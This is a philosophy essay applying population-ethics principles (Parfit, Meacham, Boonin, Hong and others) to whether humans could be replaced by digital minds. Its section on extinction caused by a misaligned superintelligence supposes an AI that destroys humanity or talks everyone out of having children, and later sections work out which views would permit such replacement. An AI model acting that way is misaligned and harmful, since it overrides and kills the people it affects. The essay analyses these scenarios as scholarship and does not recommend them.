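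Meacham's Harm Minimizing View gives the more natural verdict about the buttons. If we create Amy alone, she is 99 below Bobby, her counterpart in the outcome where only he exists. The other three options do no harm, so the view allows them and forbids us to create Amy alone. But the verdict changes if we have already created Amy and must decide whether to create Bobby. Because Amy exists before this choice, Meacham's conditions match her with herself, and we do no harm whether or not we create Bobby. The view therefore allows us to end up with only Amy if we choose in two steps, although it forbids that outcome in a single choice.

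Perhaps we should judge the steps together. Under resolute choice, we settle on a permissible long-term plan and then keep to it, even where we could have chosen differently without the plan. If we planned to create both Amy and Bobby, we must go on to create Bobby. Thornley denies that the past can matter in this case, where it makes no difference to anyone whose interests are at stake, but does not reject resolute choice in general.

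A reader called MichaelStJules gave a related reply when debating Thornley about *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (EJT 2024), a shorter, online version of the argument that Thornley posted as EJT. On this reader's view, what we may do depends on which outcomes are still possible. Before Amy exists, creating Amy alone is wrong because Bobby alone is still possible. Anyone who creates Amy should therefore bind herself beforehand to creating Bobby. If she doesn't, she has already made her mistake, and she is then free to have Bobby or not.

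MichaelStJules compares this with the case of a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A selfish driver who can read faces perfectly will take him to town only if the hitchhiker will pay on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker has no selfish reason to pay, so he will die in the desert unless he binds himself in advance. EJT replies that the hitchhiker should bind himself because it is best for him, but binding ourselves to create Bobby is not better for Amy. If it is better for Bobby, we seem to have a reason to create him in any case. And if we cannot bind ourselves, we still have to decide whether we may decline to create Bobby once Amy exists. If we may, the rope matters after all. MichaelStJules accepts this and does not find it very objectionable.

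The reply is better than that concession suggests, because it exposes a gap in the proof. Step 3 assumes that if it is wrong to pull both levers, the wrong must lie in pulling the right lever. It could instead lie in pulling the left lever while expecting to pull the right one later. Pulling both levers would then involve wrongdoing with or without the rope, and nobody would have a duty to create Bobby after Amy exists. It would also be easier to say for whose sake the duty holds, because the wrong would occur before Amy exists, when a defender can still appeal to Amy's rights, to the de dicto comparison or to the Selection Requirement.

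One problem with this is that whether we may create Amy depends on what we will do later, possibly decades later. A woman who could have a child at level 1 now and another at level 100 in fifteen years would do wrong by having the first unless she later had the second. People who accept neutrality may dislike this, but if they hold a wide view, they already accept something close to it. Someone who doesn't foresee the later choice does nothing wrong at any point, which seems right, since we often excuse people for what they could not have known.

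Lukas Gloor, another participant in the discussion, would judge such a woman more leniently. He thinks creating only Amy is wrong when we could easily have created Bobby instead, because doing so shows that we gave almost no thought to the interests of possible people. If Amy and Bobby did not know which of them would get the better life, they might want us to create both, or neither, or only the happier person, but they would never ask us to create only the less happy one. Gloor thinks waiting fifteen years would be commendable but not required, because it is not easy for someone who wants a child. He also thinks the later opportunity is a new decision, and that the earlier one no longer matters by then.

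Gloor's suggestion fits common attitudes to parenthood better than a strict rule about sequences does. It also treats a wrong choice as a careless one, so it applies less readily to losses that nobody causes carelessly.

### What it costs to give up neutrality

Parfit avoids the difficulty because his principle does not include neutrality. It ranks outcomes, and neither a rope nor the order in which we pull the levers affects the ranking. On the Wide Collective Principle, it is better if Bobby exists than if he doesn't, whether or not Amy exists.

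A ranking of outcomes does not by itself imply what we must do, but Parfit also makes a claim about wrongness. In his view, an act that makes things go much worse is wrong whenever we had an alternative that harmed nobody, violated no rights and was morally unobjectionable in every other way. He uses this to condemn the choice to have a diseased child instead of a healthy one, but it also applies to having no child. People receive 99 fewer units of benefit if we create Amy instead of Bobby, and 100 fewer if we create nobody. If creating Amy makes things go much worse, then so does creating nobody, and it is wrong not to create Bobby when doing so would burden nobody.

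Parfit draws a similar conclusion about humanity, though not about a single child. He thinks it would be wrong to choose the thousand-year lives that would leave no future people, and wrong to increase or ignore risks to humanity's survival. In practice, a duty to have happy children would seldom apply to a couple, because bringing up a child is a heavy burden. It would matter more for a government that could bring about a much larger happy population with little burden on anyone. People who came to person-affecting views because of Narveson's slogan would give up the part that attracted them if they accepted this duty.

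### Boonin's defense of the narrow verdict

A narrow view also escapes the problem of stages. It permits creating Amy instead of Bobby, so it permits pulling both levers with or without the rope. Thornley notes that Spencer considered a two-stage case of this kind in 2021 and concluded that we should accept the narrow verdict. A narrow view also permits replacing ten billion future people at level 80 with ten billion others at level 30.

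This is easier to defend as a claim about acts than about outcomes. EJT presents the philosopher Tomi Francis's argument against the claim that it is no worse to create a worse-off person instead of a better-off one. Suppose Adam exists in every outcome.

| Outcome | Adam | Eve | Steve |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 99 | 100 | never exists |
| E | 100 | 99 | never exists |
| F | 99 | never exists | 1 |

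D and E are equally good, since Adam and Eve just swap levels. E is better than F, because it is better for Adam and has Eve at level 99 instead of Steve at level 1. So D is better than F. Adam is at level 99 in both, so they differ only in that D contains Eve at level 100 and F contains Steve at level 1. Someone could avoid this conclusion by denying that "better than" is transitive, or by letting the comparison depend on what else is possible. Boonin doesn't need to do either, because he agrees that creating Steve would make things go worse and denies only that it would be wrong.

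Johansson borrowed the argument about Wilma from Boonin: her choice makes nobody worse off, so it harms nobody, so it wrongs nobody, so it isn't wrong. According to Risberg (2022), in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, Boonin allows that some of these premises may be too strong, but thinks that suitably weakened versions still lead to the same conclusion. He argues that every attempt to solve the problem by rejecting a premise fails, and that we should accept the conclusion.

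Suppose a wealthy society chooses a risky energy policy that makes its members slightly better off, and five hundred years later toxic waste kills tens of thousands of people who would not have existed under a safe policy. Boonin acknowledges that his principle implies the choice was not wrong, and he calls this the Even More Implausible Conclusion.

Boonin tries to make such verdicts easier to believe by comparing them with our duties to give aid. A rich person could give an aid agency a fairly small sum that would enable it to save a distant child's life. Most people think it would be much better to give the money, but not wrong to keep it. If we may sometimes let things go much worse, perhaps Wilma may too. Parfit called this Boonin's main example, but according to an editor's note, Boonin had written to him to say that it wasn't.

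Parfit replies that the comparison with aid does not show that an act must be worse for someone to be wrong. We may keep our money because giving it away is a burden, and morality may not demand that we bear every such burden. To test Boonin's principle, we should therefore consider cases in which avoiding the worse outcome burdens no one. If Wilma could have a healthy child without any burden to herself or anyone else, Parfit thinks it is clearly wrong for her to have the diseased child.

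This is a good reply to the analogy, and it applies directly to the test cases about future populations. Present people are equally well off in every option in those cases, so nobody can justify the swap by pointing to the burden of avoiding it. Real choices about energy usually involve some burden, so we would have to ask whether it is large enough to justify the swap.

But Parfit's reply relies on his claim that we must not make things go much worse when we could avoid it without any moral flaw. That claim also leads to a duty to create happy people, as the case of Bobby shows, so a defender of neutrality has an independent reason to reject it. She could restrict it to choices in which someone will come into existence whatever we do. It would still imply that Wilma acts wrongly, but it would amount to a wide view, and Thornley's levers would again be a problem for it.

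### Lives not worth living

Risberg objects that Boonin's argument proves too much. Suppose that if Wilma conceives now, she will have Dora, who will suffer greatly all her life from an incurable disease. If she first takes a daily pill for two months, she will have a healthy son, Rocks. Nobody could plausibly say that Wilma may have Dora just because she finds the pills inconvenient.

Yet if Dora had never existed, she would have had no level of welfare, not even zero. So she would not have been better off, and Wilma has not made her worse off. On Boonin's premises, Wilma has not harmed or wronged Dora, and has done nothing wrong.

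One repair assigns a welfare level of zero to people who never exist. Wilma then harms Dora. But suppose she instead has Pebbles, who has a disability but whose life is worth living. Rocks never exists, so he too is at zero, and he would have been much better off if Wilma had waited. Her choice therefore harms him, and Boonin can no longer say that it harms nobody.

Another repair is to say that we harm someone if we cause her to be in a bad state, whether or not she would otherwise have been better off. This account also covers Dora's suffering. But Elizabeth Harman and Molly Gardner, who favor such accounts, count Pebbles's disability as a bad state too.

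Boonin reviewed Risberg's article for the journal and suggested repairs of his own. He proposed that an act can also harm someone by giving her a life not worth living that she would not otherwise have had. Risberg replies with a case in which Wilma would have conceived Dora an hour later if she had not done so at once, and Dora's life would have been equally bad. Dora would have had such a life anyway, so on the new definition Wilma does not harm her.

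We could avoid this by removing the comparison, so that giving someone a life not worth living is always a harm. Risberg thinks this account is hard to motivate because it combines comparative and non-comparative kinds of harm.

Boonin also suggested that Wilma might violate Dora's rights without harming her. Risberg grants that this would distinguish Dora from Pebbles, but asks why we shouldn't instead say that an act may wrong someone if it harms her in some respect, even if not overall. Pebbles's disability is bad for her in some respect, so this principle does not imply that Wilma's choice to have Pebbles is permissible. We need a reason to prefer Boonin's principle if a weaker one explains the clear case and avoids a conclusion that even Boonin finds counterintuitive.

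Risberg has shown that Boonin's premises need repair, but a narrow view does not have to rest on them. Its defenders can drop the comparison and say that Dora's life is bad for her in itself, as Parfit said about Sam and his fifty years of suffering. They would then have to explain why a bad life can count against creating someone when a good life never counts in favor, and Parfit thought no such view could be true. So the clear wrong done to Dora doesn't refute the narrow verdict about Pebbles, but it makes the narrow view depend on an asymmetry that Boonin's argument was not designed to support.

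### A third option

Thornley's own objection to narrow views does not rely on these cases, since everyone in its example would have a life worth living. Expanded Non-Identity adds one option to the choice between Amy and Bobby. The last column shows how far each option leaves people below the best they could have had, under ordinary identity.

| Option | Amy | Bobby | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
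| Create Amy | 1 | never exists | 9 |
| Create Bobby | never exists | 100 | 0 |
| Create both | 10 | 10 | 90 |

On narrow views, we may create Amy when the only alternative is to create Bobby. Thornley argues that these views have no acceptable verdict when we can also create both.

Suppose first that we may still create Amy alone. We could instead have created both people at level 10, which would have made Amy ten times better off, given Bobby a good life, and made the two equal. A defender can reply that this would have left Bobby 90 below what he could have had, so Amy cannot reasonably demand it. Thornley answers that the harm to Bobby is a reason to create him at level 100, not a reason to create Amy alone, since he then gets nothing. This seems right, because leaving Amy at level 1 to avoid creating Bobby at level 10 benefits neither of them.

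Suppose instead that we may create both. Then we may reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 in order to add Amy, whose life would be mediocre. This lowers total welfare from 100 to 20, so even the total view forbids it, though many people dislike that view for letting us make people worse off for the sake of extra people. A defender might say that Bobby has less of a claim because his existence depends on our choice, since we could have created Amy alone. Thornley replies that the same Bobby exists in both options being compared, and that we are not entitled to make his life much worse just because we could have chosen not to create him. Allowing us to create both is the least defensible of the three positions, at least for anyone who began with a concern for particular people.

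The remaining possibility is that we must create Bobby. Adding the option to create both then makes it wrong to create Amy alone, even though creating both would also be wrong. Thornley compares this with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who is said to have ordered apple pie when the choice was apple or blueberry. When the waiter returned to say there was also cherry, Morgenbesser said that in that case he would have the blueberry.

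A defender can reply that the new option gives us relevant information, namely that Amy could have lived at level 10. If we create her at level 1, she can therefore complain of a shortfall that she would not otherwise have had. We learn nothing comparable about the apple pie. In the table, Bobby's option is the only one with no shortfall. This reasoning also resembles Parfit's rescue case, where saving one stranger becomes wrong when we could save two at the same risk. But in that case we may save both strangers, whereas here we may not take the option that grounds Amy's complaint.

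Thornley also argues that switching to Bobby doesn't benefit Amy, because she loses a life worth living. The philosopher Joe Horton calls this the problem of backfiring complaints, since a person's complaint about how well she lives makes it wrong to create her. We can't be required to switch for Bobby's sake either, or we would have been required to choose him when there were only two options. And if the harm to Amy counts against creating her while her good life counts for nothing, the same reasoning has bad results in other cases, such as Thornley's example of a woman in the early stages of a pregnancy with twins. However she divides her time and money, each twin could have had more, so these reasons favor ending the pregnancy.

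Even so, this is the best of the three answers for a narrow view. Meacham's wide view also lets a forbidden option make another option wrong. In the Mere-Addition Paradox, it implies that the availability of Equal makes it wrong to choose Uneven, even though Equal is itself forbidden. If Meacham can defend this by saying that harm depends on what else was possible, so can defenders of a narrow view.

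Thornley points out that adjusting the numbers can make either of the other answers less attractive. If Amy and Bobby would each live at level 20 when we create both, creating Amy alone is even harder to justify. If they would each live at level 2, creating both is harder to justify.

For whole populations, the third option would limit what a narrow view permits. Suppose we could have ten billion people at level 80, ten billion others at level 30, or all twenty billion at level 40. If a narrow view responds to complaints in the way just described, it permits only the population at level 80, because only then is nobody worse off than they could have been. If we could not have had all twenty billion people, the same view would let us replace the population at level 80 with the one at level 30. So whether it permits the replacement depends on whether we could have had the larger population,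 which the view forbids anyway.

### Replacing a population step by step

Populations mostly change through separate decisions by families, towns and governments. Suppose that over several centuries a thousand councils each decide to found a town on poor land, where ten million people will live at level 30. A thousand other councils each decide not to found a town on good land, where ten million different people would have lived at level 80. None of these decisions affects anyone else. Together they produce ten billion people at level 30 instead of ten billion others at level 80, but no council chose between the two populations.

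If a single law had settled all two thousand questions at once, and only these two results were possible, a wide view would forbid the law that led to the population at level 30. The law would tie the decisions together as the rope ties the levers. When the councils decide separately, a permissive wide view allows every decision. A restrictive view would require a council to found a town on good land because other councils, perhaps centuries earlier and on another continent, founded towns on poor land. That is harder to believe than what the view implies in Thornley's example of the friend, because the friend made the earlier choices herself.

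The best reply for a single person was that it is wrong to create Amy while expecting to decline to create Bobby. That reply also fails here, because the councils that found the poor towns are not the ones that turn down the good land, and they may sincerely expect others to settle it. No council is careless in Gloor's sense, and none has a plan that resolute choice could require it to follow. A government with authority over all the councils could adopt such a plan, and a wide view could then require it to prevent the replacement, but without a common authority the requirement applies to no one.

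A narrow view has no difficulty with the sequence, because it also permits the replacement as a single choice. Under Parfit's Collective Principle and the total view, each refusal to settle the good land is objectionable, whatever the other councils do. The objection would hold even if nobody had founded a town on poor land, because it concerns the people who could have lived at level 80 and never will.

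## What the principles say about transitions to advanced AI

A transition to advanced AI would change who lives in later centuries, as an energy policy would, and it might also change what kind of beings they are. Suppose that ten billion future humans would otherwise live at level 80, and that the people alive now fare equally well whatever happens. A transition could then turn out in any of these ways:

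- Humans continue, but AI changes work, politics and family life for the worse, and ten billion other humans live at level 30.
- Ten billion digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, exist in place of the humans and live at level 30.
- Ten billion digital minds exist in place of the humans and live at level 200.

Nobody dies early in these cases, and the humans who are replaced have not yet been conceived. The table's verdicts depend on the assumptions that digital minds have welfare, that we can measure it on the same scale as human welfare, and that we know what will happen. The verdicts come from applying the principles to these cases, and Parfit, Meacham, Frick and Pummer did not themselves reach these conclusions about AI.

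| Position | 10 billion other humans at 30 | 10 billion digital minds at 30 | 10 billion digital minds at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow views | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Parfit's Dual Principle | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Harm Minimizing View | Wrong | Wrong | Required |
| Frick's Selection Requirement | Wrong | Wrong | Required, if we create either population |
| Pummer's view | Wrong if they suffer more | Wrong if they suffer more | Required if they suffer less and are at least as happy |
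| De dicto duties to "whoever exists" | Worse | Worse | Better |
| De dicto duties to "the human beings alive in 2150" | Worse | No verdict | No verdict |

If AI causes one future human population to replace another, only the cause of the replacement is new. Digital minds complicate matters because they may be much cheaper to copy than humans are to raise. Suppose ten trillion of them would live at level 30. Their total welfare would be 375 times that of the ten billion humans, while each human would be only about 2.7 times as well off as each digital mind. Even on Masny's tenfold rule, a total about 27 times greater would be enough to make the digital population better. The Dual Principle therefore gives humans little protection against replacement by worse-off digital minds if there are very many of them. The Harm Minimizing View still forbids the replacement, however many extra minds exist.

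### Better-off successors

The principles that count against replacing humans with worse-off minds also count in favor of replacing them with better-off ones. Ten billion digital minds at level 200 would receive 2,000 billion units of benefit, compared with 800 billion for the humans. Each digital mind would also receive more than each human, so Parfit's principle ranks the replacement higher in both ways. If the transition harms nobody, violates no rights and is otherwise unobjectionable, his claim about wrongness implies that it would be wrong to have human descendants instead.

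The Harm Minimizing View directly implies this verdict, provided that humans can have digital counterparts. If we keep the human future, each of the ten billion humans is 120 units worse off than a counterpart, for a total harm of 1,200 billion units. If we replace that future and present people lose nothing, there is no harm.

The view can even require a violent transition. Suppose the transition would kill the eight billion people alive now, and each would lose 40 units of welfare by dying early. The total harm would be 320 billion units, far less than 1,200 billion. A right not to be killed could forbid the transition, but we would have to add that right to the view.

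Pummer's view also implies that if digital minds would be at least as happy as humans and suffer less, having human descendants would be wrong unless present people had strong enough reasons to want them. The humans' suffering would count against creating them, and their happiness would give us no permitting reason to do so.

We could try to block these results by refusing to compare humans with digital minds. Meacham's conditions allow any two future people to be counterparts, but we could add a rule that humans have only human counterparts. Frick's requirement applies when the standards for two lives are of the same kind, and we could say that human and digital well-being are of different kinds. On the de dicto approach, we could limit our duties to "the human beings alive in 2150". If digital minds replaced us, nobody would fit that description, so there would be nothing to compare.

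Each of these changes also removes the objection to digital minds at level 30, because a digital life can no longer be judged against the life of a human at level 80. The objection to replacing humans with worse-off humans remains.

The role "our descendants" is less definite. If digital minds are our descendants, we do better by them when they live at level 200 than we do by human descendants who live at level 80. If they are not, no one fills the role after the replacement. Someone who wants to condemn replacement at level 30 without welcoming it at level 200 needs a reason that counts against the first but not in favour of the second. Partiality towards our own kind might be such a reason, but it concerns our relation to humans, not how much good people would receive.

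### Hong's argument against replacing humanity

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) tries to defend humanity without appealing to partiality. He assumes that only well-being makes outcomes good and that what we ought to do depends only on how good the consequences are. He also assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems could be what Bostrom and Shulman call super-beneficiaries, which turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than we do. In his example, the resources that support one happy human could instead support ten "supers", each with a hundred times the human's well-being.

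Hong uses the name Beneficent Replacement for the claim that this exchange makes things better. If the claim is true, we can replace humans one at a time, improving the world at each step, until only supers remain. By transitivity, the final world is better than all the earlier ones. Each step raises both total and average welfare. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, also favors each step, because the ten newcomers are all better off than the human they replace.

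Hong then considers two kinds of person-affecting view. On a strong view, one world can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for some person. On a weak view, this is just one of several respects in which worlds can differ in value. He tests them with a choice about the environment:

| | Present people | Future population A | Future population B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 100 | never exists | 100 |
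| Exploit | 110 | 50 | never exists |

On a strong view, exploiting can't be worse, since nobody is worse off. On a weak view, it can be worse because of something else, such as total or average welfare, but those considerations also favor the supers. This is a published version of the same symmetry, though Hong's weak views are not Parfit's wide principle.

The strong view blocks Beneficent Replacement, but it must treat the populations as incomparable. If it called them equally good, it would face the same problem as neutrality about the value of outcomes. A better life for one additional super, "Super Siri", would make her world better than the one without her, although nobody in that other world would gain. Hong wants to avoid so much incomparability and also to say that replacing humanity completely is worse.

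His own theory, Group Prioritarianism, gives priority to worse-off groups. If *W*<sub>s</sub> and *W*<sub>h</sub> are the total well-being of supers and humans, the value of an outcome is

*g*(*W*<sub>s</sub>) + *g*(*W*<sub>h</sub>)

where *g* rises more slowly as a group's well-being increases. Suppose that supers get a thousand times as much well-being from each unit of resources, and let *g* be the square root. If humans receive *x* percent of all resources and supers receive *y* percent, we maximize √(1000*y*) + √*x*. An extra unit of resources does the same amount of good in both groups when *y* is a thousand times *x*, so the best division gives humans about 0.1 percent and supers about 99.9 percent.

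If we use a logarithm instead, humans get half of everything, however efficient the supers are. Hong uses the square root because it is simple, but the theory doesn't determine which function is right. The theory therefore gives us a reason to keep some humans but doesn't settle how many.

The verdicts also depend on how we divide people into groups. If each person is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to a single group, it becomes something like the total view. Hong suggests that relevant groups differ in features that explain large differences in well-being, as humans and supers do. He doesn't offer a full account of these groups, and thinks we should develop one partly by using our judgements about how to share resources. That is reasonable, but a theory refined this way gives little independent support for the verdict that humans deserve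 a share.

Another problem is that splitting a group can seem to create value. If each group contributes the square root of its total well-being, one group with 1,000 units contributes about 31.6 to the value of the outcome, whereas two groups with 500 each contribute about 44.7 together. Slightly oppressing bald people might then improve the world by making them a separate group. Hong avoids this by holding that populations containing different groups are incomparable. He admits that, on this view, creating a group through oppression does not make the outcome worse.

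The same principle limits what Hong can say about our third transition. If digital minds would exist only by replacing the humans, the two futures contain different groups, and under it neither future is better. Hong's theory protects humans from losing everything to supers once both groups exist, but it doesn't show that a future with only humans is better than one in which supers take their place. He considers a weaker principle that allows such comparisons, but acknowledges that replacing humanity might then be an improvement.

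Hong also discusses the objection that his theory, like the average view, makes verdicts depend on the welfare of people long dead. For example, whether to give a chocolate bar to an Egyptian or to an equally well-off non-Egyptian can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Hong thinks some sensitivity to history is welcome, because it can support reparations for a group whose members are now as well off as their former oppressors.

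In the other objection, a few royals are very well off, while an enormous population has lives barely worth living but more total well-being than the royals. If *g* levels off quickly enough, we do more good by creating one more royal with a merely acceptable life than by doubling the well-being of everyone in the larger group. Hong replies that we could measure the welfare of groups differently, or accept the result. Anyone drawn to the theory by concern for disadvantaged groups would find the result hard to accept.

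Group Prioritarianism resembles a person-affecting view in form. Hong rewrites Narveson's slogan to favor making groups happy and to be neutral about making happy groups. But a group receives only what its members receive. When the theory gives humans resources that would have produced a thousand times as much well-being for supers, the good of the individuals concerned can't justify that choice. The theory is about fairness between groups, and it doesn't change what the wide principles imply.

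Hong also mentions non-consequentialist reasons not to replace valuable things with still more valuable ones. These reasons would count against replacement by either better-off or worse-off successors, so they are more likely to provide the one-way protection that wide principles lack.

### Extinction caused by a misaligned superintelligence

A transition might also kill the people alive now, if a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) pursues goals that conflict with ours and destroys humanity. Nearly everyone agrees that the suffering and early deaths would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about whether extinction would be bad in any other way.

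Some philosophers think the badness of human extinction depends entirely on how it comes about. Narveson held that we have no duty to keep humanity going if people freely choose not to have children. If a superintelligence used good arguments, without coercion, to persuade everyone to make that choice, philosophers who share this view would have no objection. If it killed everyone instantly and painlessly, their verdict would depend on whether death harms the person who dies.

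Others, including Parfit, also object to the loss of everything that would have followed. They point to the welfare of future people, the science and art that nobody would continue, or the disappearance of the only moral agents we know of. On this view, even voluntary extinction could be a disaster, and the loss of the future might be far worse than the deaths.

A third view is that a world without humans would be better. The philosopher David Benatar holds this view, but he and most others who share it condemn killing people to bring that world about. They could therefore regard a superintelligence's attack as a horrifying way to reach a better state.

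Wide views that include neutrality agree with Narveson as long as nobody takes our place. But the superintelligence might have welfare itself, or create other minds that do, and extinction would then be a replacement. If we set aside the harm to present people, the Harm Minimizing View has odd implications here. It permits replacing future humans at level 80 with machines that have no welfare, because this is just a way of creating nobody. It forbids the replacement if the machines would have good lives at level 30, and requires it if they would live at level 200. A view of this kind can't explain why someone would fear a future of unconscious machines more than a future of moderately happy ones. Parfit's principle can, because lives at level 30 give some benefit to those who live them, while a world of machines without welfare benefits nobody.

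Whether humanity would be extinct depends on what we mean by "humanity". Bostrom has defined it as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include a superintelligence that killed us all. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. People who agree that we must prevent human extinction may therefore disagree about what has to survive.

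### The debate over AI successors

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, defended a hopeful view of succession in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that digital intelligences or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. His reasons were that no government or organization can decide for humanity how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

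This prediction would not make succession good even if it were correct. Sutton welcomes succession for other reasons. He thinks people have tried for thousands of years to understand intelligence, and that designing it would be a great success. He also sees this as a major stage in the history of the universe, in which design takes over from replication. On whether AIs belong to humanity, he said we can choose to say "they are our offspring and we should be proud of them" or to be horrified.

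If that is right, the de dicto approach can't tell us whether to welcome digital successors, because we would be choosing who counts as our descendants and then judging the outcome by that choice. Another problem, Patel said, is that even if AIs were part of humanity, it would not follow "that we should feel super comfortable", since we would also worry about handing power to a generation of human Nazis. He proposed giving AIs good values, as we try to do with children, without planning their lives in detail. Sutton asked whether there are values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said we can still teach children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

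Sutton's condition protects people now alive, but not the future humans who would otherwise have existed, since they can't consent. The condition also distinguishes his view from the Harm Minimizing View, which could require the transition against everyone's wishes.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, uses the phrase "Worthy Successor" for an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), former congressman Brad Carson told a symposium on the idea, "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" Vox reported that Faggella called him brave for entering "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". The successionists there believe AIs could become our moral superiors, and the article calls for a new humanism in reply.

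Carson and Faggella may disagree about two kinds of succession, one in which AI systems make the important decisions and one in which they are the only beings left whose lives can go well or badly. Wide principles apply directly only to who lives and how well, so they could favor a future in which AIs govern ten billion flourishing humans, or one in which humans govern ten billion flourishing digital minds. Being wiser or morally superior doesn't make a successor's life better for it unless we add a theory of welfare on which it does.

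The strongest argument for succession that wide principles can support is that a digital life matters as much as an equally good human life. A defender can add that killing everyone alive today would be a tragedy even if a valuable digital civilization followed. A critic can reply that no list of abstract qualities, such as intelligence or complexity, captures what makes human life good, so an AI with more of them need not have a better life. This is a fair reply to Faggella's admiration for what surpasses us, but it doesn't work against someone who stipulates that the digital minds would live better by whatever standard is correct. The critic must then defend a reason that doesn't depend on whose lives would go best, such as a right to protect our own future.

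### Whether digital minds have welfare, and how to count them

We can't apply these principles until we know whether digital minds have welfare. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that they might have strong desires with few or no conscious experiences. Such a mind could live very well if welfare consists in getting what one wants, but it might have no welfare if welfare consists in pleasant experience. As Hong acknowledges, whether AI can have welfare is an open question, and finding out how much it has would also be hard.

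How digital welfare compares with ours depends on how we measure time. Suppose a human lives eighty years and gains one unit of welfare each year, for a total of 80. A digital mind thinks a hundred times as fast, runs for two years and is just as happy at each experienced moment. Its total is 200 if welfare grows with experienced time, but only 2 if welfare grows with clock time. The Harm Minimizing View therefore requires us to replace humans with such minds in the first case and forbids it in the second.

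In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) list this among the uncertainties that affect how much welfare digital minds could have. They also note that welfare might vary only within a narrow range, so that no individual could fare vastly better than a human. Their working assumption, which is more cautious than Hong's example, is that digital minds will be about as energy efficient as humans at producing consciousness and will become more efficient over time.

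How we count individuals matters more to wide principles than to the total view. Suppose a digital population consists of ten billion running programs, each with 30 units of welfare, in sets of ten copies that work closely together. We could count ten billion minds at level 30, or we could count each set as one mind with ten streams of experience, which gives one billion minds at level 300. Total welfare is 300 billion units either way. Thornley's case of the divided person raises a similar question about when two lives belong to one individual.

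| How we count the copies | Total welfare, against 800 billion for humans | Total view | Harm Minimizing View |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion minds at 30 | 300 billion | Worse | Wrong |
| 1 billion minds at 300 | 300 billion | Worse | Required |

The rows don't differ in what anyone experiences. On the second count, a billion of the humans have counterparts who are 220 units better off, so keeping the humans does 220 billion units of harm and replacing them does none. If copies added nothing to one another's welfare, there would be a billion minds at level 30, and the view would again forbid the replacement. To apply a principle that compares people one by one, we therefore have to decide whether copies are one person or several, a question the total view can ignore here.

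We also have to decide how much more weight to give present people's claims than the others. In the violent transition, present people lost 320 billion units of welfare, and the humans who would follow had 1,200 billion fewer units than their digital counterparts. Losses to present people would have to count 3.75 times as much for the harms to balance. A narrow view makes the claims of present people decisive when the future humans would have good lives, while Parfit's No Difference View gives present people's losses no extra weight in ranking the outcomes.

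### Choosing without knowing the outcome

All these figures rest on the assumption that we know what a transition will bring. Thomas shows that extending a neutral view to uncertain outcomes is harder than it looks. Suppose we must minimize expected harm and can create Eve, who will live at level 100 if a coin lands heads or tails, but at level −1 if it lands on its edge. Creating her carries a minute chance of slight harm and creating nobody carries none, so we would have to create nobody. Since any new mind might have a bad life, the rule would forbid creating anyone, human or digital, whenever all else was equal.

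We might instead compare each person's expected welfare, counting never existing as zero. But then failing to create a happy person looks like a harm to her, which begins to undermine neutrality. In another of Thomas's cases, Adam and Eve can both live at level 10, or Adam can live at 15 while Eve almost certainly never exists. On this method, Eve's expected welfare falls from 10 to nearly zero, which outweighs Adam's gain of 5, so it would be wrong to benefit Adam.

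Thomas proposes three principles for reducing uncertain choices to certain ones:

- For each person, all that matters is how likely she is to have each pair of welfare levels, one under each option. Which coin toss produces which pair makes no difference.
- In each possible state of the world, all that matters is how many people have each pair of levels, not who they are.
- Multiplying the number of people, while keeping the same pattern of interests, makes no difference to what we ought to do.

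Together, these principles imply that how a theory ranks options with known outcomes determines how it ranks options with uncertain ones. If we maximize total welfare when outcomes are known, we maximize expected total welfare when they are uncertain. If we maximize average welfare when outcomes are known, we maximize expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people when they are uncertain, which is not the same as maximizing expected average welfare.

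Thomas applies the method to a "wide" and "hard" view. A hard view forbids creating additional happy people if this makes people who will exist anyway worse off, while a soft view sometimes permits it. To compare two options, we add up three effects. The first is the gains and losses to people who exist either way. The second is the difference in welfare between the two groups of people who exist in only one option, with the larger group's welfare scaled down in proportion to the smaller group's size. The third is the welfare of the extra people in the larger group, which counts only if their lives would be bad. Under uncertainty, we use expected numbers and expected welfare.

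Suppose we can either keep ten billion future humans at level 80 or gamble on a transition to advanced AI that might produce ten billion digital minds at level 200. The table shows how likely success must be for the gamble to be better on this view, if present people lose nothing.

| If the gamble fails | Total view | Thomas's wide, hard view |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody with welfare exists in the future | More than 40 percent | Any chance above zero |
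| 10 billion digital minds live at level −100 | More than 60 percent | More than 60 percent |

If failure means an empty future, a 1 percent chance of success produces an expected 100 million digital minds with a total of 20 billion units of welfare. We compare them with a proportional share of the humans, 100 million people with a total of 8 billion units. The other 9.9 billion humans are extra people with good lives, so their welfare has no weight on the wide, hard view. The view therefore requires the gamble, even though there is a 99 percent chance that nobody will exist.

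The result doesn't depend only on Thomas's principles. If the gamble fails, we create nobody, which neutrality permits. If it succeeds, we create the better-off population, which a wide view requires. So whatever happens, the gamble ends in an outcome that we could permissibly have chosen, and sometimes in the only permissible one.

Losses to present people can change this verdict. At a 1 percent chance of success, the expected gain is 12 billion units, so the gamble would be wrong if the eight billion people alive now lost more than 1.5 units each on average. A serious risk of killing them would easily exceed that threshold, but a peaceful transition might not, even with a high chance of an empty future.

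When failure would create miserable digital minds, the wide view is as cautious as the total view, because their bad lives count in full. This case fits Thomas's practical conclusion that a great many views support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives, including views that give us no reason to create good ones.
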